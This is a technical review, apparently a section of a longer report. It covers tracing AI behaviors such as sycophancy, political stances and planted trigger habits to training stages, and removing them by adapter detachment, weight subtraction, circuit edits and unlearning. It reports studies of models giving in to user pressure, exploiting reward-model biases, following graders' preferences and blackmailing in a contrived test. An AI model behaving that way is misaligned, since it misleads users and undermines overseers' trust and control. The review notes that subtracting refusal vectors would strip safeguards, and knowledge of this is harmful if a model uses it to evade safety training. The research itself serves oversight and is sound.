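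Another experiment is closer to an audit. A hair-color classifier can learn to rely on gender because hair color and gender are correlated in the training photographs. Zhang and colleagues divided one such classifier's training into ten stages and scored each stage by how much it taught the model about gender. Retraining without the two highest-scoring stages lowered the log-likelihood the model assigned to the person's gender by 0.113, and retraining without the lowest-scoring stage raised it by 0.086.

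The method saves time only when an auditor has several stages to compare. For LoRA training of language models with up to 410 million weights, attribution took about 1.4 to 1.8 times as long as the training itself, so retraining once without a suspected stage would have been faster. The formulas also cover only a basic optimizer with momentum, while developers usually train large language models with Adam, which rescales the step for each weight.

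### Comparing saved checkpoints

The method that takes the least compute is to run the same test on the checkpoints from before and after a stage. The difference in results shows what the stage added to the training before it. It matches the stage's effect on the final model only if later training neither strengthens nor erases that change. If A came before B in the example, the measured effect would be 2 points for A and 28 for B. In the opposite order, it would be 26 for A and 4 for B.

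Two studies used this method on sycophancy and reached different conclusions. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr et al., 2026) tested checkpoints of SmolLM3 3B, OLMo 3 7B and Tülu 3 8B on three benchmarks. After SFT, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they were after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. In contrast, *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying et al., 2026) found that sycophancy in the same OLMo 3 7B rose from 12% after SFT to 32% after DPO.

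Both studies measured how often a model gives up a correct answer when the user objects, which was one of three benchmarks Yang and colleagues used. On that benchmark, OLMo 3's rate rose only from 60.5% to 63.8% with DPO. The difference between the studies' results probably comes from their tests. Blank and colleagues used multiple-choice questions that every model they studied answered correctly, so the models may have been more confident in those answers. Yang and colleagues used mathematical and medical questions, with user objections that escalated to arguments and citations.

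*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) explains more of the disagreement. It separately measures how far a user's claim moves a model and how firmly the model held its answer. Training can make a model hold its answer more firmly, so that it changes its answer less often even though it gives the user's claim just as much weight. Across 13 checkpoints, the paper also finds two behaviors with different origins. Base models already shifted toward a claim in the prompt, and they shifted more when the claim came from a professor than from an unreliable person. But base models mostly kept their answers when a user objected without giving a reason, while every post-trained checkpoint changed its answer more often than its base. If a test mixes the two behaviors, its results may therefore point to either pretraining or post-training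 as the source, depending on the mixture.

A test's average score can also hide what a training stage did. In *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, Huang and Cai (2026) tested 741 checkpoints from 30 training histories. They gave each model a moral question with a verdict already filled in as its own answer, then had the user disagree. In most cases, the models gave in before post-training began. For OLMo 3 7B, the increase in reversals caused by an opposing opinion rose from 24 to 59 percentage points within 2,000 steps, when the developers introduced instruction-style data late in pretraining.

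Post-training mostly determined which questions a model gave in to pressure on. To predict this for the finished Tülu 3 8B, Huang and Cai started from how models answered without pressure. Adding how the model's own preference-trained checkpoint responded to pressure removed 85% of the remaining error, while adding the responses of another model trained from the same base removed only 19%. A training stage can therefore change when a model is sycophantic without changing its average sycophancy, and comparing checkpoints by their averages would not reveal that effect.

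### How stances change during post-training

The same approach works for political and moral stances. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) asked models 550 questions on 11 topics, such as immigration and abortion, and had GPT-4o classify the answers as supportive, neutral or opposed. For each training stage, they measured how much the probability of each stance changed (drift magnitude) and what fraction of the stage had passed before that probability came close to its highest or lowest level (drift time).

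SFT changed stances quickly, even though its purpose was to teach models to follow instructions. Training a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, raised the probability of a neutral answer about immigration by 0.38. That probability was close to its peak after 9% of training. Training on Alpaca, a synthetic dataset, raised the probability of a neutral answer by only 0.01 and that of a supportive answer by 0.15. Each shift was toward the most common stance in the dataset, as 72% of the relevant WildChat examples were neutral and 67% of those in Alpaca were supportive.

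Bhatia and colleagues conclude that preference training on standard datasets hardly changes these stances. This is a little too strong given their results on climate change, where support rose by 0.20 with one preference-training algorithm (PPO) and 0.27 with another (SimPO). They attribute the generally small changes to the datasets, in which the better and worse answers in a pair usually express similar stances. When they created pairs with opposite stances and marked the supportive answer as better, DPO raised support for immigration by 0.53, while PPO left it unchanged. The effect of a preference stage therefore depends on its data and algorithm, so a finding about one model's stage may not apply to another's.

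Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* that training in only one order can't separate a stage's own effect from the effects of earlier stages. They trained three models of 7 to 8 billion weights on survey answers typical of different groups, such as Democrats and Republicans. After SFT, some models went through DPO and then GRPO (a form of reinforcement learning that compares several sampled answers with one another), while others went through GRPO and then DPO. On questions covered by the training data, all of the models favored the majority group more than the data did. This tendency was weakest when GRPO came last and remained strong when DPO came last.

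This complicates the Shapley calculation, which assumes that a model with both stages has a single rate of flattery, such as 40%. If order matters, training on A and then B may produce a different rate than training on B and then A. Adapters trained separately on the same base avoid this problem, because adding their weight differences in either order gives the same model.

### Switching off a stage's adapter

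If a stage has its own adapter, an overseer can detach that adapter and repeat the test without retraining. This assumes that the other adapters would have turned out the same without it. The assumption can fail if adapter B was trained with adapter A attached and came to depend on it, as probably happened with the inoculation adapters. Detaching A then shows the effect of removing it now, but not how the model would have behaved if the developer had never trained A.

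Liu and colleagues ran a partial version of this test on Llama 3.1 8B. They scaled back the weight change from the last training stage and counted how many answers switched to the other party's majority view. In models trained in two stages, 59% of answers switched if the last stage had turned a Republican leaning into a Democratic one, and 48% switched if it had done the reverse. If both stages had pushed toward the same party, at most 1% switched.

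The last stage may have influenced political leaning despite the 1%, because the first stage had already produced the same leaning and the model kept it without the last stage's full contribution. An auditor who detaches one adapter at a time will miss duplicates like these, and should also test the model with several detached together.

### Tracing influence to training examples

A more detailed method looks for the individual training examples behind a behavior. One common version, TracIn, estimates the influence of example z on behavior x by adding up, over saved checkpoints,

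η · ∇L(z) · ∇L(x).

The product is large and positive when learning from z moves the weights in a direction that also makes x more likely. The method assumes that each example makes a small contribution, that these contributions add up, and that the test example x represents the behavior well. It is useful for removal only if a manageable number of examples account for most of the behavior.

Nautiyal (2026), in *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, tested such methods on reinforcement learning, using a planted habit instead of a value. A model with 1.5 billion weights learned to respond to the nonsense word "frobnitz" with another nonsense word, and extra rewards early in training strengthened the habit. The attribution methods found the responsible training steps 4.1 to 4.9 times as often as chance. But ranking the steps by gradient size, which ignores the habit, found them 4.2 to 4.5 times as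 often as chance, and matched or beat the best method in two of three training runs. Within the period that contained the extra rewards, every method did about as well as chance. The study covers one small model, but it shows that an attribution method can look successful just because it finds the steps where the model learned the most.

Sycophancy may not come from a small set of training examples. Blank and colleagues searched the roughly 260,000 preference pairs used for OLMo 3 and found only 11 in which a user corrected a fact, none of which showed a model giving up a correct answer. Removing up to 60,000 examples selected by an attribution method had little effect. The cause seems to be a slight difference between preferred and rejected answers across the dataset. In about half of the pairs, Qwen3-32B wrote the preferred answer and the much less sycophantic Qwen3-0.6B wrote the rejected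 one. Training on only these pairs produced 35% sycophancy, and swapping the labels produced 0.6%.

The swap is strong evidence about cause because it changes the suspected factor and keeps the rest of the data the same. Researchers at Google DeepMind used a similar method to study why Gemini 3 Flash doubted that the year was really 2026 and why it was disposed to blackmail someone in a contrived scenario. They trained the pretrained model on 10,000 prompts from Olmo 3's data, with answers either from a larger Gemini model or from Olmo's original dataset. Both traits appeared with the Gemini answers but not with the original ones.

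Google DeepMind then looked at the 734 prompts where an answer mentioned a date. Using Gemini's answers for these prompts and the original answers for the rest produced the confusion about dates, and doing the reverse removed it. Dropping the prompts had almost no effect. The pattern was the same for blackmail with 540 prompts that involved roleplay. Google DeepMind suggests that when the clearest examples are missing, the model learns the trait from related behavior in the remaining data. Most example-level methods estimate the effect of removing a few examples, so they would probably underestimate the influence of these prompts. Swapping answers requires a second source of answers that lacks the trait, and someone has to guess which prompts to swap.

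### How developers have traced habits and dispositions

To find the cause of the goblin mentions, OpenAI compared the scores each reward signal gave to reinforcement learning answers with and without creature words on the same task. The reward for the Nerdy personality scored the answers with creature words higher in 76.2% of the datasets. This is strong circumstantial evidence, but OpenAI has not reported retraining the same model without that reward, which would directly test whether the mentions still appear.

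OpenAI measured a disposition closer to a value during a reinforcement learning run of its o3 model. It tested whether the model follows a grader's preference when another authority wants the opposite. OpenAI trained two copies of each checkpoint on invented documents. In one example, the first copy is trained on documents saying that graders reward one coding style while EU law requires another, and the second copy is trained on documents saying the reverse. Comparing how often the copies use a given style cancels out any general tendency to use it. The model increasingly followed the grader's preference as the run went on. Anthropic tested a model with a planted objective at each training stage and found that DPO made the model exploit a reward model's biases more often. Later adversarial training didn't reduce this.

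In a separate experiment, Google DeepMind researchers came close to removing a stage altogether by giving the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash only SFT. They compared these models with the released ones, which had also gone through reinforcement learning. The two versions were very similar in how often they made bad choices in ethical dilemmas, refused harmless requests, answered harmful ones and cheated on a programming task. The "added last" credit of the later stages therefore appears to be small for these behaviors, though the researchers caution that this may not hold for other model families or future versions of Gemini.

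That result doesn't rule out reinforcement learning as the original source. Developers often use answers from existing models as SFT data, and those models have been through their own post-training. Yang and colleagues raise the same concern about the open models they studied. The goblin habit may have reached GPT-5.5 this way. If so, comparing the newer model's training stages would correctly trace the habit to SFT, but an overseer would have to examine the earlier model's training to find the reward that started it.

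## Removing a behavior by subtracting weights

If an overseer knows which training produced a bad behavior, but the behavior has no adapter of its own to detach, the overseer can try to estimate which change in the weights corresponds to it and subtract that change. Researchers have tested this on image-recognition skills, toxic language and refusals. It often works, but it also affects other behaviors, and these side effects get worse as the overseer removes more.

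### Task vectors and the toxicity experiment

Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, proposed treating the result of fine-tuning as a vector that developers can add, scale and subtract. The task vector is

τ = θ_fine-tuned − θ_base,

and a developer applies it to a model with weights θ as

θ_new = θ + λτ,

where λ sets the strength. Starting from the base model, λ = 1 gives the fine-tuned model and λ = 0.5 gives a model halfway between the two. A negative λ moves the base model away from the fine-tuned one, which is called negation. Developers can also add the vectors of several tasks. With pairs of image-recognition tasks, the combined model kept 98.9% of the accuracy of the separately tuned models on average.

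In the best-known use of negation, Ilharco and colleagues tried to reduce GPT-2 Large's disposition to write toxic text. They trained a copy to write more of it, using online comments with high toxicity ratings, then subtracted the resulting task vector from the original model. They used a classifier to check 1,000 outputs from each version for toxicity, and measured perplexity on Wikipedia text to see whether the model could still write normally.

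| Version of GPT-2 Large | Toxic outputs | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.8% | 16.4 |
| Fine-tuned on toxic comments | 57% | 16.6 |
| Toxicity vector subtracted | 0.8% | 16.9 |
| Fine-tuned on non-toxic comments | 1.8% | 17.2 |
| Trained to predict toxic comments badly | 0.0% | above 10¹⁰ |
| Random vector of the same size added | 4.8% | 16.4 |

Subtraction reduced toxic outputs to a sixth of their original rate and hardly changed perplexity. It worked better than fine-tuning on non-toxic comments. Training the model to get worse at predicting toxic comments destroyed its ability to write. The random vector had no effect, so the direction of the change matters, not just its size. But perplexity is a narrow check on side effects and wouldn't show, for example, whether the model had become worse at discussing racism.

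Detaching the toxic fine-tuning would only return the rate from 57% to 4.8%, its level after pretraining. Negation subtracts further, past the pretrained weights, and gives a model that no training run produced.

Ilharco and colleagues also removed skills from CLIP, a model that matches images with text descriptions. They subtracted, one at a time, the vectors for eight tasks, such as recognizing traffic signs or types of car. In the largest version they tested, average accuracy on the removed task fell from 64.8% to 19.0%. Accuracy on ImageNet, a broad set of photographs that served as the control, fell only from 75.5% to 72.9%.

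### Weight disentanglement

It is not obvious why subtracting one skill should leave the others alone. Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023), in *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, identified the condition that makes it possible and named it weight disentanglement. Let f(x; θ) be the model's output for input x, and suppose that τ₁ and τ₂ are the vectors for two tasks with no inputs in common. The model is disentangled for these tasks if

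f(x; θ₀ + α₁τ₁ + α₂τ₂) =

- f(x; θ₀ + α₁τ₁) when x belongs to task 1,
- f(x; θ₀ + α₂τ₂) when x belongs to task 2,
- f(x; θ₀) for any other x.

Each vector then changes the output only for its own task's inputs, whatever strengths α₁ and α₂ the developer chooses within some range. To measure how far a model is from this ideal, Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues take inputs from each task and count how often the model with both vectors gives a different answer from the model with only the relevant one. In CLIP, this error was small near the base model but grew when the strengths rose above 1, which helps explain why the best strengths are usually below 1.

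Disentanglement seems to come from pretraining. When Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues fine-tuned a randomly initialized network on single tasks, it reached an average accuracy of 48.5%. Adding the task vectors together gave 5.5%, barely above the untrained network's 5.3%.

The definition doesn't cover inputs that belong to two tasks. Most values apply in every domain, so the definition fits them poorly. Refusal is an easier case, because harmful requests form something like a domain, and harmless requests can serve as the control.

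### Training in a linearized model

One way to increase disentanglement is to replace the model with a linear approximation around its base weights:

f_lin(x; θ₀ + τ) = f(x; θ₀) + τ · ∇f(x; θ₀).

Here ∇f is the gradient of the output with respect to the weights. The approximation is linear in the weights but not in the input, so the model can still compute complicated functions of x.

A model with one weight w and output w² shows the benefit of a linear approximation. Starting from w = 1, adding 0.5 to the weight raises the output by 1.25, but two such changes together raise it by 3. The extra 0.5 beyond the sum of their separate effects is the interaction. The linear approximation at w = 1 has a slope of 2, so each change raises the output by 1 and both together raise it by 2, with no interaction.

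Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues found that subtracting ordinary task vectors from the smallest CLIP model they tested lowered accuracy on the removed task from 48.4% to 24.0%. Subtracting vectors trained and used in the linearized model lowered it to 10.9%. Control accuracy was almost the same in both cases (60.7% and 60.8%) because the researchers chose the largest removal that kept at least 95% of the original control accuracy.

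Linearization makes the effects add up, but it doesn't confine them to the right inputs. Iurada, Ciccone and Tommasi (2025), in *Efficient Model Editing with Task-Localized Sparse Fine-Tuning*, point out that a task vector also has to satisfy

τ · ∇f(x; θ₀) = 0

for every x that belongs to another task. They approximate this by training only the 1% to 10% of weights to which the model's output is least sensitive. These turn out to be largely the same weights for every task, so a developer can find them without data from the other tasks.

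Porrello, Buzzega and colleagues (2026), in *Dataless Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic via Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature*, instead add a penalty to the training. In the linearized model, the average squared change that τ causes in the last-layer representations of another task's inputs is

τᵀGτ,

where G is a matrix computed once from those inputs. A developer can share a compressed version of G instead of the data. On the smallest CLIP model, subtracting a vector trained this way lowered accuracy on the removed task from 48.4% to 3.4%, while control accuracy only fell from 63.3% to 62.4%. Ordinary fine-tuning reached 20.4% and 60.5%. This is close to a clean removal, but the penalty seems to have been computed from ImageNet, which was also the control. The result therefore shows that a developer can protect a skill chosen in advance. It says less about skills that nobody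 thought to protect.

These gains may not carry over to language models. Iurada and colleagues tried to remove language skills from T5-Large, a text model from 2019. Ordinary subtraction lowered accuracy from 51.7% to 41.5%, and linearized training did no better, at 41.4%. Their own method reached 37.2%. On the largest CLIP model, the same three methods lowered accuracy from 65.5% to 20.6%, 10.9% and 10.7%, respectively. Linearized training also took nearly twice as long per step on T5-Large, and the developer would have to deploy the linearized model to get the full benefit of the method. None of these experiments tested whether subtraction can remove a value.

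### Contrastive weight steering

A vector made from toxic comments contains more than toxicity. The model also learns the length, topics and style of online comments, and subtracting the vector removes some of that too. Contrastive weight steering, which Constanza Fierro and Fabien Roger proposed in 2025, is meant to isolate the behavior. The developer fine-tunes one copy of the model toward a behavior and another toward its opposite, then subtracts one from the other:

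d = θ₊ − θ₋.

Suppose the first fine-tuning changes the weights by s + b and the second by s − b, where s is the shared change and b is specific to the behavior. Subtracting the second change from the first cancels s and gives d = 2b. The developer can then add αd to the model's weights to strengthen the behavior or subtract it to weaken the behavior. In practice the shared parts won't match exactly, so some of s will remain in d.

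In *C-Δθ Circuit Restricted Weight Arithmetic for Selective Refusal*, Kasliwal, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) tested the method on refusal, which is a value. They used six Llama and Gemma models with 1 to 12 billion weights, and five categories of request: crime, hate speech, health advice, legal advice and sexual content. For each category, they trained one copy of a model to begin its answers with a refusal and another to begin by complying with the same requests. They then added the difference between the two copies' weights to the original model and measured refusals on 500 requests from the category and 500 harmless ones.

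The second copy seems to matter a lot. When Kasliwal and colleagues trained Gemma 3 4B only to refuse requests about crime, it refused 99.8% of them but also 57.0% of harmless requests. With the contrastive difference added at strength 1, it refused 83.6% of crime requests and 2.2% of harmless ones. Part of this gap probably comes from strength, because they didn't try scaling down the version trained only to refuse. Still, training on only refusals teaches a model to refuse in general, and the contrast should cancel some of this.

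### Using a direction to monitor training

A behavior direction could also help an overseer watch a training run. At each checkpoint, the overseer would compute the weight difference Δ since the start of the run and measure how well it lines up with d:

cosine similarity = (Δ · d) / (‖Δ‖ ‖d‖).

If d is a direction for misalignment, a rising value would be a warning even if the model hadn't yet misbehaved in any test.

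In *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) tested a similar monitor that uses directions in the model's internal states instead of its weights. They tracked seven directions related to alignment while fine-tuning four models with 7 to 9 billion weights. Across 468 checkpoints from three datasets, the monitor missed 1.8% of the dangerous checkpoints and raised false alarms on 2.0% of the others. On a fourth dataset, harmless fine-tuning also moved the internal states a long way, but the pattern across all seven directions still distinguished dangerous runs from harmless ones. This suggests that a monitor with only one direction would be less reliable.

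Another experiment gives a reason for caution about doing the same with weights. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes removing a small set of directions from a model's internal states throughout a fine-tuning run that would normally cause broad misalignment. The misalignment didn't develop, whereas removing an equal number of random directions left it at 27.5%. Removing the original set from the weight updates instead made no difference, apparently because other weight changes led to the same internal states. This suggests that a model can acquire the same disposition through different weight changes, some of which might not line up with d. The experiment doesn't test the weight monitor directly, because its directions came from internal states and not from contrastive fine-tuning.

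### How side effects grow with strength

An overseer who subtracts a direction has to decide how much of it to subtract. Park and Cho (2026), in *Platonic Task Arithmetic*, measured this trade-off for eight image-classification skills in six families of models similar to CLIP. Their main method doesn't subtract a task vector directly. It records how fine-tuning changes the similarity between images and text labels, and computes a matrix A that would reproduce the change. To remove the skill, they multiply the model's representation of each image by

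I − λA,

where I is the identity matrix, which by itself changes nothing. They write this change into the model's last layer. Because the measurements don't depend on a model's architecture, they can come from a different model than the one being edited.

At half strength (λ = 0.5), using measurements from other models, the edit lowered accuracy on the target skill by 23.0 percentage points. It also lowered accuracy on the two controls, by 1.0 point on CIFAR-100 and 1.7 on ImageNet. At full strength, accuracy fell by 35.2 points on the target skill, 4.5 on CIFAR-100 and 6.7 on ImageNet. Going from half to full strength therefore lowered target accuracy by only about 12 more points, and for each of those points, CIFAR-100 accuracy fell nearly seven times as much as it had in the first half.

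Park and Cho followed four of the model families to higher strengths. The table gives changes in percentage points from original accuracies of 58.3% on the target skill, 77.0% on CIFAR-100 and 71.5% on ImageNet:

| Strength λ | Target skill | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | −12.1 | −0.1 | −0.5 |
| 0.5 | −22.1 | −0.9 | −2.2 |
| 1 | −32.9 | −5.1 | −8.4 |
| 2 | −43.0 | −18.1 | −24.5 |
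| 4 | −51.0 | −42.8 | −50.0 |

Raising the strength from 2 to 4 lowers the target skill by another eight points and each control by about 25. Nothing in the calculation of A protects other skills, so once the target skill is mostly gone, a stronger edit mainly damages everything else. An overseer should use the lowest strength that removes enough of the behavior.

How much an edit appears to harm other skills also depends on the control dataset. Park and Cho also tried ordinary subtraction of task vectors within single models. It removed 30.1 points of the target skill, and the models lost only 1.6 points on ImageNet but 13.4 on CIFAR-100. An auditor who had tested only ImageNet would have called this edit selective. Selectivity also varied by model. At full strength, the matrix method removed 14.8 points of the target skill for each point lost on CIFAR-100 in OpenCLIP, but only 4.7 in EVA-CLIP.

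These curves are for skills, and values can change less smoothly. When Kasliwal and colleagues raised the strength of a health-advice edit on Gemma 3 4B from 1 to 1.5, refusals of harmless requests rose from 4.2% to 40.2%.

### Editing only a selected circuit

One possible cause of such side effects is that the edit changes parts of the model that have little to do with the behavior. In *Steer2Edit*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) make this argument about steering a model's internal states. They say that pushing the whole model in one direction reduces its general usefulness more than necessary, and propose small weight edits to selected attention heads and neurons instead.

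Kasliwal and colleagues apply the same reasoning to contrastive weight steering. They run the model on a harmful request followed by the beginning of a refusal, then on the same request followed by the beginning of a compliant answer. They use the two runs to estimate how much each output channel of the feed-forward layers contributes to the difference in the model's predictions. The top 15% or 20% of these channels form what they call a circuit, which contains less than 5% of the model's weights. They then train the refusing and complying copies as before but block updates to all weights outside the circuit, much as gradient routing does.

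The table compares this edit with one that changes all layers of Gemma 3 4B. Each cell gives the percentage of requests refused in the category, followed by the percentage of harmless requests refused:

| Category | Original | All layers, strength 1 | All layers, strength 1.5 | Circuit only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crime | 34.8 / 0.4 | 83.6 / 2.2 | 96.0 / 7.8 | 90.8 / 2.8 |
| Hate speech | 64.6 / 0.4 | 86.4 / 1.0 | 92.4 / 1.4 | 91.0 / 1.2 |
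| Health advice | 4.6 / 0.4 | 47.2 / 4.2 | 89.0 / 40.2 | 52.2 / 9.6 |
| Legal advice | 1.0 / 0.4 | 23.8 / 3.2 | 81.8 / 34.4 | 36.8 / 11.2 |
| Sexual content | 8.0 / 0.4 | 83.0 / 3.6 | 99.0 / 32.2 | 74.2 / 3.2 |

Kasliwal and colleagues conclude that steering all layers causes many more refusals of harmless requests. This is clearly true at strength 1.5, where they make the comparison, but at that strength the all-layer edit also refuses far more requests in three of the categories. At strength 1 it looks about as selective as the circuit edit. It does better on sexual content, refusing 83.0% of requests compared with the circuit edit's 74.2%, while refusing harmless requests at nearly the same rate. The sweep shows more convincingly that the all-layer edit is sensitive to its strength and easy to overdo.

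A second comparison is more favorable to circuits. The alternative here edits the same kind of feed-forward matrices in every layer but doesn't select channels. For crime, Llama 3.1 8B refused 86.0% of the criminal requests and 15.4% of the harmless ones with this broader edit, compared with 83.6% and 2.6% with the circuit edit. For sexual content, however, the model refused about 64% of requests in the category with either edit, and it refused more harmless ones with the circuit edit (7.2% vs. 3.8%).

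It is also unclear how much the choice of channels matters. To test this, Kasliwal and colleagues edited the channels that had scored lowest for relevance. On Llama 3.1 8B, the average refusal rate across categories was about 20 points lower than with the circuit edit, but on Gemma 3 4B it was only about 4 points lower. All of these results come from single training runs.

An edit to a small part of the weights can still change a wide range of behavior. After the crime edit, Llama 3.1 8B refused 100% of a small set of problematic requests related to legal advice, up from 65%, and 97.5% of a set related to sexual content, up from 67.5%. The circuits overlap heavily. For an average pair of categories, 57% of the channels in either circuit were in both, while two random selections of the same size would share about 11%. This spillover is useful to a developer who wants a safer model, but it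 makes selective removal harder because an overseer who took out the crime edit would also lower refusals in the other categories.

The edits also had side effects on skills. Scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, stayed within 1.5 points of the original scores on the two models tested most thoroughly. But the sexual-content edit lowered Llama's score for following precise instructions from 73.9% to 65.4%.

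These edits all add refusals. Kasliwal and colleagues warn that subtracting the same vectors would suppress refusals, and plan to share the vectors only with people they have vetted. They leave open whether the method would work for sycophancy or for deliberately hiding abilities. A refusal usually begins with recognizable words, which makes its circuit easier to find than the circuit for a behavior with subtler signs.

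### Detaching an adapter and subtracting an estimate

Suppose a deployed model has the weights

θ = θ₀ + Δ_bad + Δ_rest.

If the developer kept Δ_bad in its own file, detaching it leaves exactly θ₀ + Δ_rest. Other components may have come to depend on it, as the inoculation adapters showed, but no part of Δ_bad remains in the weights. If the developer never stored Δ_bad separately, an overseer has to estimate it, for example with contrastive fine-tuning. Write the estimate as Δ_bad + e, where e is the error. Subtracting it at full strength gives

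θ₀ + Δ_rest − e.

The error is now part of the model, and it can affect behaviors that had nothing to do with Δ_bad.

The error can be large even when the edit appears to work. If an estimate has a cosine similarity of c with the true change, subtracting it at the best possible strength leaves a remainder √(1 − c²) times the original length. At c = 0.9, that is 44%. When Park and Cho estimated a skill's matrix from a different model, its average similarity to the one estimated from the edited model was only 0.39, which would leave 92%. Yet both estimates removed the skill to a similar degree. Across the same four model families, the model's own estimate lowered the score on the target skill by 36.3 points, on CIFAR-100 by 2.7 and on ImageNet by 4.2. Estimates from other models lowered them by 32.9, 5.1 and 8.4. The worse estimates therefore differed mainly in doing more damage to other skills,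 and a test of the target skill alone would have missed most of the difference.

Subtraction also requires the overseer to choose a strength by testing, which detaching does not. Kasliwal and colleagues tried a range of strengths and looked for the one that produced the most refusals of harmful requests while keeping refusals of harmless ones below 10%, or 15% for health and legal advice. This works only if the overseer already has good tests for both the behavior and the subtraction's side effects.

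Unlike detaching an adapter, subtraction can target dispositions that no adapter contains, such as the toxicity GPT-2 learned in pretraining. But if the estimate is poor, most of the original change remains in the weights, and the edit only counteracts its effect. An overseer therefore has more reason to run a relearning test after subtracting weights than after detaching an adapter.

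## Whether a removed behavior stays removed

A model that no longer shows a behavior may still contain most of what produced it. Developers often keep training a model after they edit it, and anyone can fine-tune a model with public weights, so a hidden behavior can return without anyone intending it. Methods that try to erase something from a trained model's weights have often failed to prevent this, although most of the evidence is about knowledge rather than behaviors. Deleting the only part of the model that learned the behavior works much better, but training in stages often breaks the conditions this method needs.

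### Removal and suppression

Unlearning methods are meant to make a trained model forget something without retraining it from scratch. *SoK* (Ren, Xing and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, defines the ideal result as the model the developer would have got by training without the unwanted data. It sorts the methods by intention. Removal-intended methods are meant to eliminate what the model learned from that data. Examples are gradient ascent, which trains the model to get worse at predicting the unwanted text, and subtracting a task vector. Suppression-intended methods are meant only to change the output, for example by training the model to answer "I don't know", and may leave the knowledge in the weights.

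Ren and colleagues also discuss growing evidence that many methods meant to remove a behavior only suppress it in practice, so an auditor can't rely on a method's stated aim. The difference is easier to see with adapters. Detaching the adapter that introduced a behavior removes its source, while attaching a second adapter to counteract the behavior only suppresses it. Both models might pass the same behavioral tests right after the edit.

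### The relearning test

A relearning test separates the two cases by training the model a little more. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, apply a strict version of this test to knowledge. They divide the facts to be forgotten into two sets, T (80%) and V (20%), chosen so that each reveals as little as possible about the other. They unlearn both sets, fine-tune the model on T alone, and then test it on V. One of their datasets contains the dates of twentieth-century events. Relearning one date shouldn't teach the model another, so if it can answer questions about V again, the weights must still have contained those answers.

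With most removal methods, the removed behavior comes back. Studies from 2024 and 2025 found that brief fine-tuning restores much of the knowledge that unlearning was meant to remove, and in one rigorous evaluation the recovery was above 88%. Even fine-tuning on harmless, unrelated tasks can undo some of the unlearning. These findings are about removing knowledge, not values.

Xiao and colleagues offer an explanation. They recorded the activations of Llama 3.1 8B on the text to be forgotten and found the principal directions, ordered by how much the activations vary along each one. A few dominant directions accounted for most of the variation. Unlearning mainly changed the activations along these, and relearning often reversed more than 90% of that change. Under a linear approximation of training, the share of the change along direction k that relearning reverses is about

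1 − exp(−c · σ_k² · T_r),

where σ_k² is the variance along that direction, T_r is the number of relearning steps and c is a constant. If c · σ_k² · T_r is 3 for a dominant direction, relearning reverses 95% of the change. For a direction with a hundredth of the variance, it reverses only 3%. Dominant directions contain structure that all the texts share, so training on some of the texts restores it for the rest.

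The proposed repair removes the dominant directions from the activations before computing the unlearning loss, which pushes the changes into minor directions. The table gives accuracy on four-option questions about knowledge useful for cyberattacks, where guessing scores 25% and the original model scored 57.6%. All four rows start from the same unlearning method. "Filtered updates" is an earlier technique that removes dominant directions from each weight update.

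| Version | After unlearning | After relearning |
|---|---|---|
| Basic method | 27.3% | 55.8% |
| With the repair | 26.0% | 52.0% |
| With filtered updates | 20.2% | 37.2% |
| With both | 25.9% | 31.6% |

The repair does little by itself, and most of the improvement comes from the earlier technique. Together they bring the score after relearning fairly close to guessing and hardly change general knowledge (64.7% against 65.1%). The choice of directions matters. When Xiao and colleagues instead removed the same number of middle-ranked or random directions, accuracy after relearning was 36.9% and 37.6%, respectively, about the same as with filtered updates alone. They did not test whether clever prompts or compressing the weights would bring the knowledge back.

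Damage also builds up when a developer removes one thing after another. Wuerkaixi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Localization of Knowledge Negation for Continual LLM Unlearning*, had a model unlearn five sets of facts about invented authors in turn. Because the sets resembled one another, each removal also weakened the model's memory of the sets still waiting. Removing those at full strength then removed too much, and general ability fell further than when each removal started from the original model. Their method also subtracts task vectors, but it trains them less hard on facts the model has already half forgotten and confines them to fewer weights. It kept over 95% of general ability, while some other methods lost all of it. An overseer who detaches stored adapters avoids this buildup because the subtracted weights are known exactly and don't have to be estimated.

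### Removal by construction

A developer doesn't need unlearning if the unwanted data only ever changed a part of the model that can be deleted. GRAM works this way for topics of knowledge, and it resisted relearning about as well as data filtering did. SISA, an older approach from 2021, uses whole models as the deletable parts. The developer splits the training data into shards, trains a separate model on each and combines their predictions. To forget a document, the developer discards the model trained on the shard that contained it and trains a new one on the shard's remaining documents. The removal is exact, but the developer has to maintain many models. SISA also suits facts better than values, because a disposition found throughout the data would be in every shard.

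*Separable Expert Architecture* (Schneider, Schoenegger and Bariach, 2026) applies the idea to individual users. All users share a frozen base model and four adapters for security, programming, data and general tasks. Each user also has a folder of 2 to 5 megabytes that contains preferences among the shared adapters, vectors that adjust style (such as formality) and a small personal adapter. Everything learned from a user stays in the folder and out of the shared weights, so deleting the folder removes it all.

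To check this, Schneider and colleagues generated answers without the user's folder and compared their word frequencies with those of saved answers from the unpersonalized model. A case passed if the difference was no more than twice the normal variation between samples. The pass rate was 82% on Phi-3.5-mini and 89% on Llama 3.1 8B. The failures are almost certainly due to chance, because both sets of answers came from the same weights. With a limit of three times the normal variation, the pass rates rose to 97% and 99%. But a check this noisy could also miss a small leftover effect. The test covered only four users, all invented, and their different specialties made them easier to keep apart.

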